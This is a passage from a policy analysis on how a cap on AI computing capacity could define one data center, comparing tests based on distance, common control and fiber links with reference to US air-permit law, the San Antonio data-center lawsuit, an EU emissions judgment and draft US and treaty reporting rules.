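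Applying the quarter-mile rule to data centers would be a mistake because a circle with that radius covers about 126 acres, and Epoch puts the Abilene campus at 875 acres. To count a campus that size as one data center, a rule would also have to group buildings on continuous land, as the Clean Air Act's does.

For other industries, EPA follows Idsal's memorandum. The agency lists it on *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, a web page for developers that covers data centers' emissions, not their computing. Idsal dropped dependence as a factor and considered only physical proximity. Under her interpretation, properties that don't touch are adjacent if they are nearby or neighboring, even if a strip such as a right of way separates them. She set no distance, and state agencies with their own approved programs do not have to follow her interpretation.

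Idsal's reading is easier to apply than the old letters, but a builder still has to guess what "nearby" means. It also helps companies that want their operations counted separately. The National Tribal Air Association's *Fact Sheet on EPA’s Interpreting “Adjacent” for New Source Review* (2018) objected to an earlier draft because separated sources could count as minor and avoid the stricter permits. Idsal did advise regulators not to let a company use the new reading to separate its activities if it had benefited from counting them as one source. A compute cap could do the same, for example by treating a campus as one site if its owner had obtained a grid connection or tax break for it as a single project.

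### Power plants as support facilities

The old approach applies most strongly to power plants built for a single customer. Such a plant is a support facility, meaning that it exists to serve the main business and would make little sense without it. EPA's guiding question for many years was which activities "comprise or support the primary product". A dedicated gas plant fits that description at least as well as the brewery's landfarm did.

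The Stanton Road gas plant powers Colossus 2, a data center across the state line with the same parent company. The NAACP's *Comment on Draft Clean Air Act Prevention of Significant Deterioration Construction Permit* puts the capacity of the plant's 41 planned turbines at about 1,200 megawatts. A regulator following EPA's older letters would probably have treated the plant and the data center as one source, as EPA did with facilities 1.8 miles apart that shared a pipeline. Under Idsal's reading, the power lines don't matter, and it is doubtful that properties nearly a mile apart are neighbors. The plant and the data center also have different industry codes, although EPA has traditionally given a support facility the code of the business it serves.

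It isn't clear whether Mississippi considered joining the plant and the data center when it issued the plant's permit in March 2026. The state's environmental department (MDEQ) called the plant a "separate standalone" project in its *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025), but that letter was about temporary turbines that xAI wanted to run during construction, so it probably meant separate from those turbines, not from the data center. Any discussion of the question is most likely to be in the department's response to public comments, released on 7 March 2026. The NAACP's *Letter of Protest regarding Election Day Hearing* (2026), sent the next day, did not raise it. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) appealed the permit in April on behalf of the NAACP and two other groups. The state's Permit Board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according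 to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026).

Joining the plant and the data center would not have changed the type of permit the plant needed. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over 27 turbines that xAI installed before it had a permit, alleges that those turbines alone could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold. The change would have affected the data center more. Any generators on its grounds would have become part of a major source, and adding more could have required the stricter permit if emissions rose significantly.

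A power plant holds no chips, so counting it as part of a data center adds nothing to the total under a compute cap. But if a support facility belongs to every data center it supports, a shared plant could link several into one. The Stanton Road plant would join Colossus 2 and Colossus 3. It might also join them to Colossus 1, eight miles away, because Rozier (2026), reporting on the permit hearing, wrote that xAI wanted the turbines to serve two data centers across the state line. Conversely, if separate plants meant separate data centers, Meta could divide Prometheus by its gas plants. A sensible cap would treat a shared plant as evidence for joining two data centers but give no weight to separate plants, since a growing campus tends to acquire them anyway.

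### The state line

The Clean Air Act's three conditions do not prevent a source from crossing a state line. But state and local agencies issue most air permits for data centers, and Mississippi's agency cannot issue one for a building in Memphis. EPA came closest to addressing this in its 2016 rule, when it rejected a method of joining oil and gas sites partly because one source might then extend into the territory of several permitting agencies.

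The agencies may also read the same words differently, and could lawfully reach opposite conclusions about the same turbines and data center. Tennessee is in the Sixth Circuit, where *Summit* binds EPA. Mississippi is outside it and runs its own approved program, so its regulators could take the old view that a plant and its customer count as one source.

A compute cap in state law would have a bigger problem. Suppose Tennessee and Mississippi each limited a site to 500,000 H100e. A company could build up to the limit on both sides of Stateline Road and have a million H100e within a few hundred feet while complying with both laws. This is plausible because *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Musk announced two more data centers on the Mississippi side in late October.

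A federal cap would avoid the problem if one agency applied it on both sides of the state border. Without a federal cap, each state could count chips across the border when ruling on buildings in its own territory. Mississippi might refuse a permit for a new hall in Southaven because the building across the road in Tennessee had already used up the allowance. Its regulators would then depend on chip counts from Tennessee that they have no power to demand.

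### Epoch's working definition

Unlike EPA, Epoch AI wrote its definition with computing in mind, though for a database rather than a law. It requires the buildings to be near each other, share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. The 10-kilometer distance is a rule of thumb.

The result is close to the Clean Air Act's test as Idsal read it. Both require nearness and some form of common control, and neither depends on whether the buildings work together. The main difference is that 10 kilometers is about 25 times the distance in EPA's oil and gas rule.

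Such a generous distance suits a database, because if Epoch joins two campuses that someone else would separate, the ranking changes but there are no legal consequences. A regulator would need a firm number and would also have to consider whether a shared operator is enough without a shared owner. Crusoe probably operates the eight Stargate buildings in Abilene and may operate Microsoft's site next door. If so, a literal reading of the "or" between owner and operator would make them one data center, although the chips belong to different companies.

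### Cliffs, chains, roads and neighbors

With any fixed distance limit, a small difference in distance can sharply change how much compute counts as one site. Under a limit of 10 kilometers, Colossus 1 is a separate site with 276,000 H100e, well within the illustrative cap. Under a limit of 10 miles, the same buildings belong to a site that also includes Colossus 2 and has 1,388,000 H100e by Epoch's November figures.

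A developer could also deliberately place sites just past the distance limit. A square 50 kilometers on a side has room for about 36 sites spaced 10 kilometers apart. At 500,000 H100e each, they could hold 18 million, close to the worldwide stock of 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report. In practice, electricity would run out first, because at Abilene's ratio of power to computing, those sites would need about 14.6 gigawatts of IT power, nearly as much as all 96 data centers in Epoch's database have today.

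A legislature could make the cutoff less abrupt by setting two distances and judging the cases in between individually, as the federal energy regulator does for small power plants. It could also do without a number, like Idsal, but it would lose the predictability that made distance attractive. For most purposes, though, an abrupt cutoff is tolerable, because a developer who puts sites far enough apart to count separately has to pay for a second location. A cap on large training runs is the exception if the developer can lay fiber between the sites cheaply.

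A distance rule is harder to apply to a chain of buildings. Suppose a rule joins buildings within 400 meters of each other, and a developer builds 20 halls in a row, 300 meters apart, with 100,000 H100e in each. If the regulator follows the chain from hall to hall, the row is one site with 2 million H100e. If the regulator measures only from the first hall in each site, the third hall is 600 meters away and starts a new site, so the row becomes ten lawful sites of 200,000 H100e each.

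EPA called this "daisy chaining" and decided against it in the oil and gas rule. In its example, well site B sends waste water to tanks at site A, less than a quarter mile away, so the two are one source. A later site C is close to B but more than a quarter mile from A, and it remains separate even if it uses A's tanks. EPA feared that a chain could stretch for miles and become something no reasonable person would call a plant. It also expected little benefit from chaining, because other federal and state rules would still limit emissions from the smaller sources.

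A compute cap would have no such backstop, so the case for following the chain is stronger. Otherwise, the developer in the example could escape the cap by arranging buildings in a line, and Meta's 27 buildings along the New Albany Business Park are already close to that arrangement. To address EPA's fear, regulators might follow a chain of buildings under common control only up to an outer limit of, say, 10 kilometers from the largest building.

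Roads that divide a site are the easiest problem to solve. For greenhouse gas reporting, EPA's *Section 98.6 of Subpart A* treats properties under common ownership or control as one facility if they touch or are separated only by a public road or other public right of way. Under the same rule, Colossus 2 and Colossus 3 would be one facility if only the road separates their land. Without such a provision, a developer could split a campus into two facilities by giving the county a strip of land for a street.

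The wording still leaves a loophole, because it covers only public strips. A developer might sell a narrow piece of land in the middle of a campus to a friendly company and argue that the two halves no longer touch. Measuring between buildings instead of property lines would close this loophole. When EPA asked where to start measuring the quarter mile, several states preferred the property boundary, while oil companies preferred the center of the site because wells often have no fence. EPA chose the center of the equipment because it was the easiest point to establish and observe. Data halls can be hundreds of meters long, so measuring from center to center could count two buildings that almost touch as separate sites. Measuring from wall to wall is better, and anyone can check the distance in overhead images. Regulators would also not have to decide whether Colossus 1 occupies 81, 96 or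 217 acres.

The most serious objection to using distance alone is that it would count unrelated neighbors as one site. In New Albany, Meta's 770,000 H100e would already exceed the illustrative cap, and Google could not lawfully run any chips across the street. A company could shut a competitor out of a business park by building first. EPA considered this kind of over-aggregation a real danger in oil and gas, where unconnected sites are often close together, and added the shared-equipment requirement partly to prevent it. Idsal considered it unlikely in most other industries, but AI developers looking for power and fiber cluster in the same places.

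Someone who wants the cap to protect neighbors might accept counting rivals' chips together. A cap aimed at training runs or treaty violations has no reason to do so, and needs to require that the buildings share something besides location. Epoch's requirement of a shared owner or operator would separate Google from Meta, but a regulator would again have to find out who runs each building, which a distance test was supposed to make unnecessary.

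## Drawing the line by ownership and control

Under a control test, two halls count as one facility only if the same person or company can direct what happens in both. Meta can't order Google to unplug the chips across the street in New Albany, so the test would count their data centers separately, however close together they are.

The strongest argument for the test is that a cap binds legal persons. When a site holds too many chips, a regulator has to fine someone, and someone has to remove chips. Suppose two competitors each run a hall with 300,000 H100e on the same road, under the illustrative cap of 500,000. Under a distance rule, the halls would count as one site that is 100,000 over the cap, but neither company has exceeded the cap itself, and neither can make the other remove chips. Neither can use all 600,000 for one training run unless the other agrees. If they agree, they will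 almost certainly sign a contract, and a control test can count the halls together from the day the contract takes effect.

A control test also prevents some evasions that would work against a test based on property boundaries. Selling a strip of land through the middle of a campus, or putting each half under a different deed, doesn't change who decides what the chips do. The test still needs a distance limit, because a rule based on control alone would cap each company's total compute instead of the compute at each site.

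### How air law defines common control

Common control is one of the Clean Air Act's three conditions for counting several activities as one source, but neither the act nor EPA's regulations define it. EPA (2018) acknowledged this in a letter to Pennsylvania's environmental department, now known as the Meadowbrook letter, and described how its interpretation of the term had changed.

In 1980 EPA said it would use a definition of control from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, as a guide. It defines control as the power to direct an organization's management and policies, directly or indirectly, "whether through the ownership of voting shares, contract, or otherwise". EPA expected difficult factual questions and decided to judge each case separately.

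EPA then read common control more broadly. In a 1996 memorandum on military bases, it looked for "the highest authority that exercises restraining or directing influence" over a source. That could include someone able to veto major pollution controls or influence production levels. Other EPA letters listed signs of common control, such as shared workers, managers, equipment or responsibility for pollution controls. The most far-reaching sign was one plant's dependence on another for something essential.

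Dependence often came from a contract, such as one company's promise to buy everything a neighbor produced or to supply everything it needed. The law firm Williams Mullen notes in *Time to Make a Change* that EPA could find common control on this basis even when the companies had no common owner. In 2009, for example, EPA found that a landfill in Ocean County, New Jersey, and the companion plant that turned its gas into energy were under common control. In 2018, the landfill company asked EPA to reverse that finding in light of newer guidance, according to EPA's reply (2019).

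The Meadowbrook letter concerned a similar pair of facilities. Meadowbrook Energy planned a plant that would turn gas from the Keystone Sanitary Landfill into pipeline-quality fuel. It expected to buy all of the landfill's gas through a pipeline, with each company owning the section on its side of an agreed point. Neither company owned any part of the other, and neither could operate, close or restrict the other's facility. The landfill had enough flares to burn all its gas if Meadowbrook stopped taking it, and Meadowbrook was looking for other suppliers.

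Meadowbrook also pointed out that if regulators put both facilities on the landfill's permit, a landfill official would have to certify Meadowbrook's compliance, with possible criminal liability, despite having no access to its equipment. The same problem would arise under a compute cap if a regulator treated two unrelated halls as one site and asked one company to certify the other's chip count.

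EPA agreed that Pennsylvania could treat the two as separate and narrowed its general reading. Common control would now depend on "the power or authority of one entity to dictate decisions of the other", and only on decisions that could affect whether air pollution rules apply or whether a facility complies with them. Influence through mutual dependence was no longer enough. According to The National Law Review, EPA wanted to avoid holding companies responsible for decisions they had no power over. When Wisconsin's regulators asked about another pair of companies later that year, EPA (2018) referred them to the same test.

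The narrow reading is fairer to neighbors but easier to exploit. Adjacent plants could escape the stricter permits if separate companies owned them and neither directly controlled the other, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2018). The reading is also less settled because EPA adopted it by letter, not by regulation. EPA left the decision to Pennsylvania because the state runs its own approved permit program.

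### The San Antonio dispute

A lawsuit in Texas raises this question for data centers. It concerns two Vantage campuses on the far west side of San Antonio, at 14270 Omicron Drive and 5207 Rogers Road. Vantage also builds for Meta and Oracle. Sierra Club and Public Citizen (2026) set out the allegations in a notice of intent to sue dated 22 July, on the letterhead of the Environmental Integrity Project (EIP), a nonprofit that works to enforce environmental law.

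Vantage began building both campuses in December 2023. It first planned about 32 megawatts of IT capacity at Omicron Drive and 48 at Rogers Road, with power from the local utility. According to the notice, Vantage then learned that it could not connect to the utility and partnered with VoltaGrid, a Houston power company, to build 423 megawatts of gas-fired generation for the two campuses. The campuses also have 151 backup diesel generators, 86 at Omicron Drive and 65 at Rogers Road.

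Texas issued four minor-source permits, which are quicker to get than major-source permits and involve no public hearing. At each campus, Vantage holds one for its diesel generators and VoltaGrid holds one for its gas plant. The groups argue that the data center and gas plant at each campus should count as a single source.

San Antonio violates the federal standard for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, so its major-source threshold for nitrogen oxides is unusually low. It fell from 100 tons a year to 50 in July 2024. VoltaGrid's limit at Omicron Drive is 0.03 tons below the current threshold.

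| Campus | Permit limit for Vantage's generators (tons of nitrogen oxides a year) | Permit limit for VoltaGrid's gas plant | Both limits together | Groups' estimate of potential emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omicron Drive | 99.8 | 49.97 | 149.77 | 3,447 |
| Rogers Road | 99.5 | 38.72 | 138.22 | 2,168 |

The combined limits exceed 100 tons at both campuses, so if the permit limits are valid, the case for a major-source permit depends heavily on whether Vantage and VoltaGrid are under common control.

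The groups base their claim of common control on the partnership. They argue that the gas plants serve no purpose except to power the data centers, which also puts the plants in the same industry category. Under EPA's older reading, their case would be strong, perhaps stronger than Meadowbrook's, since the landfill there had flares and the gas plant hoped for other suppliers. Under the 2018 reading, a court would need to know what the partnership agreement lets each company order the other to do. VoltaGrid owns the gas plants, as a Public Citizen director told Texas Public Radio, and it applied for its own permits. If Vantage can decide only how much electricity to use, it may not be dictating how VoltaGrid complies with air rules.

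The groups do not ask the court to combine Omicron Drive with Rogers Road, although Vantage Data Centers Management Company operates both. In their notice, they treat each address as a separate source, so even here common control has a geographic limit.

The court might not have to decide the control question. The groups also argue in their notice that the permit limits are unenforceable because the permits require no pollution controls, operating limits or adequate monitoring. On that view, regulators must assume that the gas engines run all year and the diesel generators run for 876 hours. Under those assumptions, which the groups' estimates in the table use, each data center and each gas plant would exceed the threshold by itself.

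The groups also say that VoltaGrid left formaldehyde out of its total for volatile organic compounds, another group of chemicals that form ozone. Adding VoltaGrid's own formaldehyde figure brings the total to about 56 tons at each gas plant, again above 50 without counting the data center. Vantage reported about 22 tons of nitrogen oxides from Rogers Road in 2025, when the gas plant was not yet running, and the groups infer that Vantage was using backup generators as the site's main power supply.

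Vantage has said little about the substance. In Inside Climate News's *Environmental Groups Contest Texas Data Centers' Air Pollution*, a spokesman said the company was committed to complying with the law and had "worked closely with the appropriate regulatory agencies", but declined to comment on pending legal matters. Texas Public Radio's *Environmental groups threaten lawsuit over West Side San Antonio data centers* (2026) attributes the same statement to both companies, but the statement covers only Vantage, and VoltaGrid did not respond to Inside Climate News. The Texas environmental agency had earlier told Floodlight that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules.

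Two lawyers with no part in the case doubted that the companies could avoid the threshold by treating the units separately. Wayne D'Angelo of the law firm Kelley Drye & Warren said, "I think the short answer is they can't", and David Spence, a law professor at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the plants were probably major sources. Neither addressed VoltaGrid's separate ownership in his published remarks. The law firm WilmerHale calls the status of data centers and their dedicated power plants a novel question in *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026), and sees more risk for developers when the two share a location, were developed together or depend on each other economically.

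The dispute went to court as soon as the required 60-day notice period ended. Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio* (2026) announced a federal lawsuit by three groups on 21 September. Beck (2026), in *AI Data Centers Accused Of Skirting Enviro Permits In Texas*, reported two groups, which matches the number that gave notice. According to Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Take Legal Action Against Illegal Data Center and Power Plant*, the companies face fines of up to $124,426 a day.

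*Nonprofits Seek To Halt Texas Data Center Support Projects* (Monterose, 2026) reported that by 3 November the groups had asked the court to pause construction of the power plants and generators. Two weeks later, *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits* (Mehta, 2026) reported the developers' response that private groups unconstitutionally take over executive power when they sue to enforce the Clean Air Act. If the court accepts that argument, the case would end without a ruling on common control.

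A federal judge in Mississippi had already rejected the same argument on 30 October, in the NAACP's suit over the turbines that power Colossus 2. She reasoned that private plaintiffs sue on their own behalf, not the government's, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). Her ruling doesn't bind the Texas court, although the same federal appeals court covers both states. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) that the Mississippi rulings have prepared the issue for appeal.

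### Whose control should count for compute

EPA wrote the Meadowbrook test for pollution, where the decisions that matter are about engines, fuel and pollution controls. The test carries over fairly well to a limit on computing capacity if the law applies it instead to decisions to install, replace or remove chips.

When several companies share a campus, their power over those decisions differs:

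- **Landowner.** A landowner can refuse a lease or set its terms, but it rarely chooses a tenant's chips. Its main advantage to regulators is that it is easy to find. The San Antonio groups identified the Vantage subsidiaries that own the two campuses from county property records.
- **Building developer.** The developer decides how much power and cooling a hall will have, which limits how many chips can run there. Most of that influence ends when a tenant moves in.
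- **Chip owner.** The chip owner normally decides how many chips to install and when to replace them, so it is the obvious company to hold responsible for a capacity limit.
- **Operator.** An operator can cut the power to a hall, and it knows how much electricity the hall uses. It usually can't tell two competing tenants to work on the same computation.
- **User.** A user with exclusive access to a hall decides what its chips compute. If the user has another hall next door, it may be able to use both for one training run.

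EPA's two readings differ most on how they treat the operator. The ability to switch off a hall is clearly a restraining influence, so under the 1996 memorandum a landlord that runs the power and cooling for two rivals might control both halls. Under the 2018 letter, it would control them only if it could dictate the rivals' decisions about chips. The narrower 2018 reading suits computing better, because a landlord that can shut down two halls still can't train a model on them. Operators would be more useful as a source of information, and a law could require them to report each hall's power use and tenants.

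Choosing between the chip owner and the user is harder because it depends on the cap's purpose. If the cap limits what a company can install, the owner's decisions matter most. If it limits the largest training run, it has to reach the user, who may own no chips. A regulator could count two nearby halls together if one company either decides how many chips both contain or has the right to decide what both compute. The same chips would then count toward both the owner's and the user's totals, but no company would be responsible for chips over which it had neither kind of control.

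A cloud company's customer should count as a user only if it has reserved specific capacity, and the test should count only that capacity. Someone who rents a few chips by the hour doesn't control the hall.

### Subsidiaries, leases and shared customers

Large developers often put each campus in a separate company. Vantage has one subsidiary for Omicron Drive and another for Rogers Road, and xAI has one on each side of the state line near Memphis. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI’s massive Georgia data center project faces legal challenges* (2026) describes a suit against an OpenAI affiliate and a county development authority over a planned 3.2-gigawatt campus near Savannah. Developers can have ordinary reasons for using separate companies, such as borrowing against one project without risking another, so the existence of these companies isn't evidence of evasion.

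Wholly owned subsidiaries are the easiest case for a control test, because the parent can direct all of them. The NAACP sued both xAI and the subsidiary that owns the Southaven gas plant. A cap that traced control to the parent would treat Colossus 2 and Colossus 3 as having one owner, even though their deeds name two.

Joint ventures are harder because a minority shareholder can have some control too, through a contractual veto over the budget or the right to appoint the manager. A regulator would therefore have to read the agreement as well as count the shares. For example, Solaris has a bare majority of the company that rents turbines to xAI, and xAI has the rest. A rule based on majority ownership would treat Solaris alone as controlling the venture, even if the agreement gave xAI such rights. The same difficulty would arise if two AI companies each held half of a hall beside their own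 campuses.

A company that has a 15-year lease on a hall and the right to fill it with its own chips controls the computing there far more than the landlord does. Chips can be leased too. Valor's fund, for example, owns some of those at Colossus 2. If a cap counted leased chips as the fund's, a developer could lower its total by changing how it finances its hardware. A cap should therefore treat a tenant with exclusive, long-term use of a building or chips as the owner.

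Shorter contracts are a problem because control can change even when the chips stay in place. If Anthropic left Colossus 1, for example, the new customer might already rent another hall nearby, and the two halls together could exceed the cap. Regulators could require companies to give notice before a large reservation takes effect, while there is still time to find another site.

When companies rent from the same landlord, the landlord's total compute should not determine whether each company complies with the cap. At the QTS campus in Fayetteville, Microsoft's chips already exceed the illustrative cap, regardless of who rents the two unfinished buildings next door. If another company rented both and equipped them like Microsoft's, it would have about 380,000 H100e and should be able to use them lawfully. If the landlord's total counted, Microsoft's excess would prevent the other company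 from doing so.

One customer may also rent from several owners. Suppose three unrelated companies each have 200,000 H100e on neighboring plots, and an AI developer reserves all of it. Each owner complies with the cap, but the developer controls 600,000 H100e. EPA's reason for narrowing common control is a good guide here. The owners can't know or veto each other's contracts, so the developer should be responsible for the total, and it breaks the cap when it signs the third contract. The rule could still require each owner to ask the customer for a signed statement of what it has reserved nearby.

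### Avoiding the cap by contract

The main objection to a control test is that rearranging ownership costs less than moving a data center. Suppose a developer wants 900,000 H100e on one campus, and the cap is 500,000. It installs 450,000 in its own hall and persuades an investment fund to buy the hall next door and install another 450,000. The developer then signs a ten-year contract for all of the fund's computing. The deeds and chip invoices show two owners, each below the cap. The developer can use all 900,000 H100e, and it pays the fund a profit margin instead of paying for a second location.

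This arrangement can be legitimate, which makes it harder to police. Renting out computing is an ordinary business, and OpenAI and Anthropic already rent much of the computing they use. A cap based only on chip ownership would let the largest users grow by renting.

Affiliate rules count companies with the same parent as one, along with any other companies the parent can direct. Beneficial-ownership rules treat whoever actually exercises the owner's powers or receives the benefits as the owner, regardless of the name on the title. Together, these rules would catch a developer that put a second hall in the name of an employee, a shell company or a friend who always follows its instructions.

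They would not necessarily catch the investment fund, which is a real company with its own money and owners. To cover it, the definition of control has to include control by contract, as the SEC's does. The rule would then count the fund's chips toward the total of whichever company has the right to use them.

A cap could include contracts without reviving the reading that EPA abandoned in 2018, under which a promise to buy a neighbor's whole output was enough for common control. Meadowbrook would have received the landfill's gas without deciding how the landfill controlled its pollution. By contrast, a customer that reserves a hall's chips decides what they compute, and a cap on training runs would regulate that power. Even EPA's narrow test could therefore cover the customer if the law names decisions about computation as well as decisions about installing chips.

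Affiliate rules go too far if they count two halls as one data center because of a small shareholding or a single shared director. Large investment funds hold shares in several competing technology companies without running any of them. Valor's founder sits on SpaceX's board, but one seat doesn't let him decide how many chips SpaceX installs. A legislature might presume that a company has control if it holds more than half of the shares or more than half of a hall's reserved capacity, and let regulators use other contract rights to prove control below that threshold.

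The remaining weakness is that public records, which the San Antonio groups used to trace landowners and operators, don't normally include partnership agreements or rental contracts. A regulator would need to see those contracts and penalize companies that leave out side agreements. It could require disclosure before allowing a developer to install chips, since developers have more reason to cooperate before the hall opens than after.

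Disclosure helps much less if the cap is part of a treaty, because a government can command every hall on its territory regardless of contracts. A literal control test would then put every data center in the country under common control and turn the site cap into a national one. Physical evidence would be more useful for a treaty, especially evidence of how quickly the government could make separate halls work together.

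## Drawing the line by fiber links and joint workloads

A government can order every data center on its territory to train one model, but the order accomplishes little unless cables connect them. A network test depends on the inter-site link, the dedicated high-capacity fiber between data centers, regardless of where the buildings are or who owns them.

The test suits a cap on the largest training run because chips can share a run only if they can exchange results, and distance and ownership are only indirect evidence of that. If no cable joins Google's chips to Meta's in New Albany, for example, they count separately, and nobody has to study deeds or leases. The test also covers the developer who rents a neighboring hall from an investment fund. To use all 900,000 H100e for one run, the developer has to connect the halls, which puts them under one cap regardless of the contracts. Only this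 test can count campuses as far apart as Microsoft's two Fairwater sites as one data center without including everything in between.

### The coal store and the conveyor belt

The European Union's emissions trading system offers a precedent for counting connected things together. The operator of each "installation" must hand over allowances equal to the installation's greenhouse gas emissions from the previous year, so the law has to define where an installation ends. It defines one as "a stationary technical unit" that carries out a listed activity, such as burning fuel with a heat input above 20 megawatts. The installation also includes "any other directly associated activities which have a technical connection" with what happens on that site, if they could affect emissions.

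CJEU (2016), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in case C-158/15, applied the definition to a 406-megawatt coal-fired power plant in the Netherlands that used about 2,500 tonnes of coal a day. The coal was kept for six months to a year at a storage site about 800 meters away, across a public road, and a conveyor belt carried it to the plant. Stored coal slowly heats up and gives off carbon dioxide. The plant's operator, EPZ, wanted to treat the coal it lost this way as fuel that had left the installation, which would have reduced the emissions it had to report. The Dutch emissions authority refused, and a Dutch court asked the Court of Justice whether the storage site was part of the installation.

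The Court held that the coal store was part of the power plant's installation. Nothing in the file showed that the store exceeded 20 megawatts, so it was not an installation by itself. But the plant couldn't run without coal, so the storage was "directly associated" with it, and the conveyor belt made the store part of the same technical process. The Court called the 800 meters and the public road between them "of no relevance". Because the store was inside the installation, the lost coal had not left the installation, and EPZ could not subtract it.

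Four years earlier, the Sixth Circuit had gone the other way in *Summit*, rejecting EPA's position that gas wells and a processing plant were adjacent because pipelines connected them. The courts were interpreting different texts. American regulations require properties to be "contiguous or adjacent", while the EU definition requires a technical connection and does not mention distance. A legislature that wants connected data centers to count as one can write a rule like the EU's, and probably should not expect a court to read that meaning into "adjacent".

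The coal case is only a partial analogy for computing. Two halls that train one model together are part of the same technical process, much as the coal store and the plant were. But EPZ's plant needed the coal, whereas a hall full of chips can work without the hall next door. A compute rule therefore has to settle whether two halls count as one data center when they *could* work together or only when they do, a question the Court could pass over.

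The Court also had no reason to set a maximum distance. The EU definition mentions a "site" only as the place where the main activity happens, so the connected activity can be somewhere else. This matters little for power plants, because conveyor belts rarely run for hundreds of kilometers. But fiber runs between most large cities, so a compute rule that copied the EU's wording without adding a distance limit could count data centers across a continent as one.

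### Three definitions written for computing

Unlike the air and emissions rules, three texts define a computing cluster by its network. Two came from the US government and required reports instead of setting a cap.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 appeared in the Federal Register (2023). It told the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster report its existence, its location and its total computing power. Until the department wrote its own conditions, a cluster had to be reported if its machines were:

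- "physically co-located in a single datacenter"
- joined by "data center networking" faster than 100 Gbit/s, directly or through other machines
- capable, in theory, of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI

A gigabit per second (Gbit/s) is a billion bits per second. The order described the machines as "transitively connected", so if machine A connects to B and B connects to C, A and C also count as connected.

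The order did not define "datacenter", so it left open where one ends. It also did not specify a number format. 10²⁰ operations per second is about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits and about 101,000 at 16 bits.

Requiring a single data center left a gap. The order used the same three conditions in a section on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Under that section, a model was presumed capable of aiding cyberattacks if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met the conditions. Suppose a customer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model across two data centers, each capable of 0.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Together they would have exceeded the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second by a fifth, but the presumption would not have applied because neither would have met the threshold alone.

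In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a replacement that no longer required the machines to be in a single data center and raised the bandwidth threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s (Federal Register, 2024). Under the proposal, a multiplication combined with an addition counts as two operations, and speeds exclude sparsity, which raises a chip's advertised speed by letting it skip multiplications by zero. BIS still did not choose a number format.

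The proposal could have counted linked buildings in different cities as one cluster. The agency's explanation refers only to "networking", but the text of the rule refers to "data center networking", so a company could have claimed that a long-distance cable didn't qualify. BIS expected the proposal to affect between zero and 15 companies at the time, all of them large.

Neither text has legal force today. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed the proposal as not finalized in November 2024. President Trump rescinded the executive order two months later, and AGORA now lists it as defunct.

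The draft treaty from MIRI has the broadest definition. It treats chips as one cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They "either are physically co-located"
- The bandwidth between separate servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s
- They "are networked to perform workloads together"

The draft limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100e and to 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit matters for chips that are slow but have a lot of memory. Eleven chips with 128 gigabytes each and half the speed of an H100 come to only 5.5 H100e, but they hold 1,408 gigabytes and would need monitoring.

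| | Executive order | Commerce proposal | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One data center | No condition | Being in one place is sufficient but not necessary |
| Bandwidth | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, or any network used for joint work |
| Size | 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 16 H100e or 1,280 GB of memory |
| Consequence | Report the cluster | Report every quarter, including plans | Move the chips to a monitored facility |

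Two adjacent halls with no cable between them are two clusters under both American texts. Under the draft treaty they are one, because the chips are in the same place. One of the draft's examples of a cluster is three servers with eight H100s each in one building. Two campuses hundreds of kilometers apart, joined by a fast fiber link, are two clusters under the executive order and one under the draft treaty. Under the Commerce proposal, they are one if long-distance fiber counts as data center networking.

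A drafter also has to decide whether a threshold applies to each link or to all of them together. Neither American text is clear about this. If the limit is 100 Gbit/s per link, a developer can connect two campuses with a hundred 100 Gbit/s links, for a total of 10,000 Gbit/s, without exceeding it. The draft treaty avoids this by adding the links up, but it does so across all the servers in a group. Sixty servers in sixty offices, each with an ordinary 1 Gbit/s connection, can move 30 Gbit/s among themselves if they exchange data in pairs, so a literal reader might call them one cluster. It would be better to compare the threshold with the total capacity of all links that run from one site to another.

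### What a link has to carry

Whether any of these thresholds is sensible depends on how much data two sites have to exchange to train one model. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The ordinary way to use two sites for one run is synchronous training, in which both keep identical copies of the model and update them together:

1. Each site takes half of the next batch of training data.
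2. Each site works out from its half how every parameter should change. The list of changes is called a gradient and is as long as the list of parameters.
3. The sites send each other their gradients and average them.
4. Both sites apply the average, which leaves their copies identical, and start the next batch.

Suppose the model has 10¹² parameters and the sites exchange one byte for each. Every step then sends 8 × 10¹² bits in each direction. That takes 320 seconds at 25 Gbit/s, 80 seconds at 100 Gbit/s, 27 seconds at 300 Gbit/s and 0.08 seconds at 100 terabits per second (Tbit/s). One byte per parameter is a low figure, and sending two or four bytes would double or quadruple these times.

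Distance matters much less than bandwidth for this kind of training. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a signal takes 0.05 milliseconds to cover 10 kilometers and 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000. Even on a 100 Tbit/s link, 5 milliseconds is small compared with the 80 milliseconds it takes to send the data.

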